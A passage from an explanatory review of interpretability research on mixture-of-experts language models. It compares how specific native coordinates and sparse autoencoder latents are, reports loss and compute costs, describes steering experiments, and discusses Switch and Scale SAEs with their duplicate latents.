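The researchers then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens, half science and half code. For 100 coordinates in each layer, a language model described the coordinate from 20 passages in which its value was highest. It then scored how well the description fitted another 20. Because a vague description can fit almost anything, they also scored it on passages from a different coordinate. If r is the average score on a coordinate's own passages and q is the average for mismatched pairs,

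specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q).

They tested SAE latents in the same way, with SAEs trained on the same outputs as the native coordinates.

| Model | Units described | Matched score r | Mismatched score q | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | Coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense | SAE latents | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Standard MoE | Coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
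| MoWE | Coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| MoWE | Randomly rotated coordinates | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| MoWE | SAE latents | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

Without the correction, the standard MoE model's native coordinates would have seemed the most interpretable, because more than half of the passages that activated them most strongly were code, and a general description such as "code" fitted many of the coordinates. With the correction, they were no more specific than random directions in the same space. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in standard experts were relatively monosemantic, because those experts' outputs overlap once the layer adds them together.

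MoWE's coordinates were about as specific as the dense model's SAE latents. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.002 to 0.070, includes zero. This comparison is better than the MoE-X one because the coordinates and latents both represent the output of the same kind of layer, in models with almost the same computation per token.

The SAEs were weak baselines, though. The researchers trained each on about 12 million activations, far fewer than the 100 million tokens that Lasy and colleagues used, and 52% of the latents in the dense model's SAEs were dead. The most important missing comparison is an SAE trained on the standard MoE model, because a developer could use that model for its better predictions and add an SAE to interpret it.

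Even a readable coordinate can have several meanings. The test used only the highest values, so it could have missed meanings that appear when a coordinate is strongly negative or weakly active. A layer also has only 768 coordinates, far fewer than the features researchers expect a language model to represent. The SAE slightly improved MoWE's specificity, which suggests that MoWE's coordinates still mix some features.

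Experts that write to separate coordinates within a layer can still overlap with experts in other layers. Every layer has an expert for coordinate 402, for example, and the residual stream adds their outputs together, along with whatever the attention blocks write there. The researchers therefore labelled each coordinate separately in each layer.

### What the design costs

The table shows each model's average loss over two runs, its size, and the number of multiply-accumulate operations per token.

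| Model | Total parameters | Operations per token | Loss on evaluation text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 103.5M | 133.2M | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2M | 133.4M | 2.417 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7M | 137.8M | 2.220 |

MoWE had a slightly lower loss than the dense model and ran almost as fast. Its loss was 0.197 higher than the standard MoE model's, which means about 22% higher perplexity. That is a large increase to accept for more readable coordinates, though the restriction on writing may not be responsible for all of it, because the standard model had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation.

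The dense model is also an unusual baseline. To match MoWE's computation per token, the researchers gave it only 455 neurons per layer, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in its residual stream. In an earlier ten-layer pilot, they trained a much wider dense model with as many parameters as MoWE. It used twice the computation per token but trained on half as many tokens, so the total computation was about the same. It reached a lower loss than MoWE, 2.828 compared with 2.961.

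It is unclear whether the design would work in larger models. After 3 billion training tokens, a ten-layer MoWE model trailed its dense counterpart by 0.108 when both had 768 dimensions and by 0.321 when both had 1,024. Adding layers rather than width narrowed the gap. The main MoWE model overtook its dense counterpart only after about 5.5 billion tokens, so the 1,024-dimension model might also have caught up with more training. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 dimensions, so the effect of width would matter in a model of practical size.

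### Changing a few coordinates

If native coordinates are meaningful, changing a few of them should have predictable effects. For the prompt "A right angle is 90", the researchers found four active coordinates with labels related to numbers and measurement. Setting all four to zero lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95% of random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15. The model still predicted "degrees", with the word's probability falling only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support for that prediction came from elsewhere.

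The researchers also copied seven values from the right-angle prompt into "A rectangle has four". This made "degrees" the most likely next word instead of "sides", though its probability was only about 10%. None of 500 random sets of seven coordinates had this effect. The researchers chose the prompts and the strength of the change after trying several, so the example shows that such control is possible but not how often it works.

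A more systematic test used 100 requests about making explosives. The researchers stored seven coordinate values from a partial refusal and added them to each request at a fixed strength. The model's next word after "I am" was then "not", which began a refusal, in all 100 cases, compared with none before. Seven coordinates chosen in the same way had no effect in the dense model. But a dense model can represent refusal along a direction that uses all the coordinates, so this result doesn't show that refusal is harder to steer in dense models. Steering along a full direction would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested only the next word, not the rest of the answer.

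### Dictionaries with their own experts

MoE-X and MoWE use ideas from SAEs to make language models more interpretable. Researchers have also done the reverse, building SAEs with experts to save computation. An ordinary TopK SAE has to compare each activation with every latent before discarding most of them, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the dictionary.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the dictionary among several smaller SAEs. For each activation a, a router assigns a probability p_i to each of them, and only the one with the highest probability reconstructs the activation:

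â = p_i E_i(a − b_pre) + b_pre.

These experts are parts of the dictionary, not of the language model. The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, a dense model with no experts. By contrast, the separate dictionaries that Bistras and Johnson built for Gemma followed the language model's own router.

Switch SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary TopK SAEs that used the same computation per activation, because they could have several times as many latents. They often reached the same error with about a tenth of the training computation, but were slightly worse when both types had the same total number of latents.

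One likely reason is that SAE experts learn duplicate latents. Mudide and colleagues counted latents whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. Almost no latents in an ordinary TopK SAE met this threshold, compared with 5–10% in Switch SAEs.

Duplicates are hard to avoid if only one SAE expert reconstructs each activation. Suppose one expert receives text about fruit and another receives text about computers. "Apples" and "laptops" are both plural, so both experts need a latent for plural nouns. Avoiding this would require dividing features into groups so that features from different groups never occur together, and Mudide and colleagues point out that language has no such perfect split. The same problem limited the toy MoE models of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which several experts had to represent the same feature because inputs containing it went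 to all of them.

### Activating several SAE experts

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to remove the duplicates with an architecture called Scale SAE. It selects at least two SAE experts for each activation and applies a single TopK across all their latents. For "apples", one expert could then supply the latent for plural nouns and another the latent for fruit, so neither expert would have to contain both latents.

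Scale SAE also makes the latents within an SAE expert less alike. If w̄ is the average of their encoder directions, it replaces each direction w with

w̄ + (1 + ω)(w − w̄),

where training determines ω. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have an average of (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.92. With ω = 1, they become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), and the similarity falls to 0.72. In the experiments, ω always became positive. An ordinary encoder could learn the new directions without this step, so any benefit must come from making them easier to learn.

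In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing SAEs with experts, but they don't give the settings for these figures there. In the detailed results, their SAE's error was 37–43% lower than the next-best SAE's when 32 to 128 latents were active. Rescaling alone more than halved the share of near-duplicates in one setting with 16 active latents.

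The comparison with Switch SAEs is reasonably fair, since both designs had 24,576 latents and evaluated 768 of them for each activation. Beating the ordinary TopK SAE is less impressive, because it had only 768 latents, no more than the number of activation dimensions. Yet the TopK SAE reconstructed activations at least as well as the Switch SAE, although Mudide and colleagues had found that Switch SAEs were better for the same computation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They also found that training was unstable when only one SAE expert was active, as in a Switch SAE, so poor training of that baseline could account for part of the improvement over it.

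Removing duplicates did not give each SAE expert a single theme. In a sentence about apples, one expert supplied latents for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruit. Another supplied two latents for the company Apple that seem to duplicate each other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialization remains imperfect.

Routing alone therefore doesn't divide features neatly among SAE experts, even though training rewards the SAE for using its limited number of latents well. Whether experts duplicate features depends strongly on how many of them can help reconstruct the same activation.

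The pressure to duplicate features should be weaker in a language model. Most MoE models activate several experts per token, and the residual stream carries existing information past the layer, so no expert has to reproduce all of it. But many of the latents that Zhuo and colleagues studied in Qwen3-30B-A3B have more than one dominant expert, so some overlap remains.
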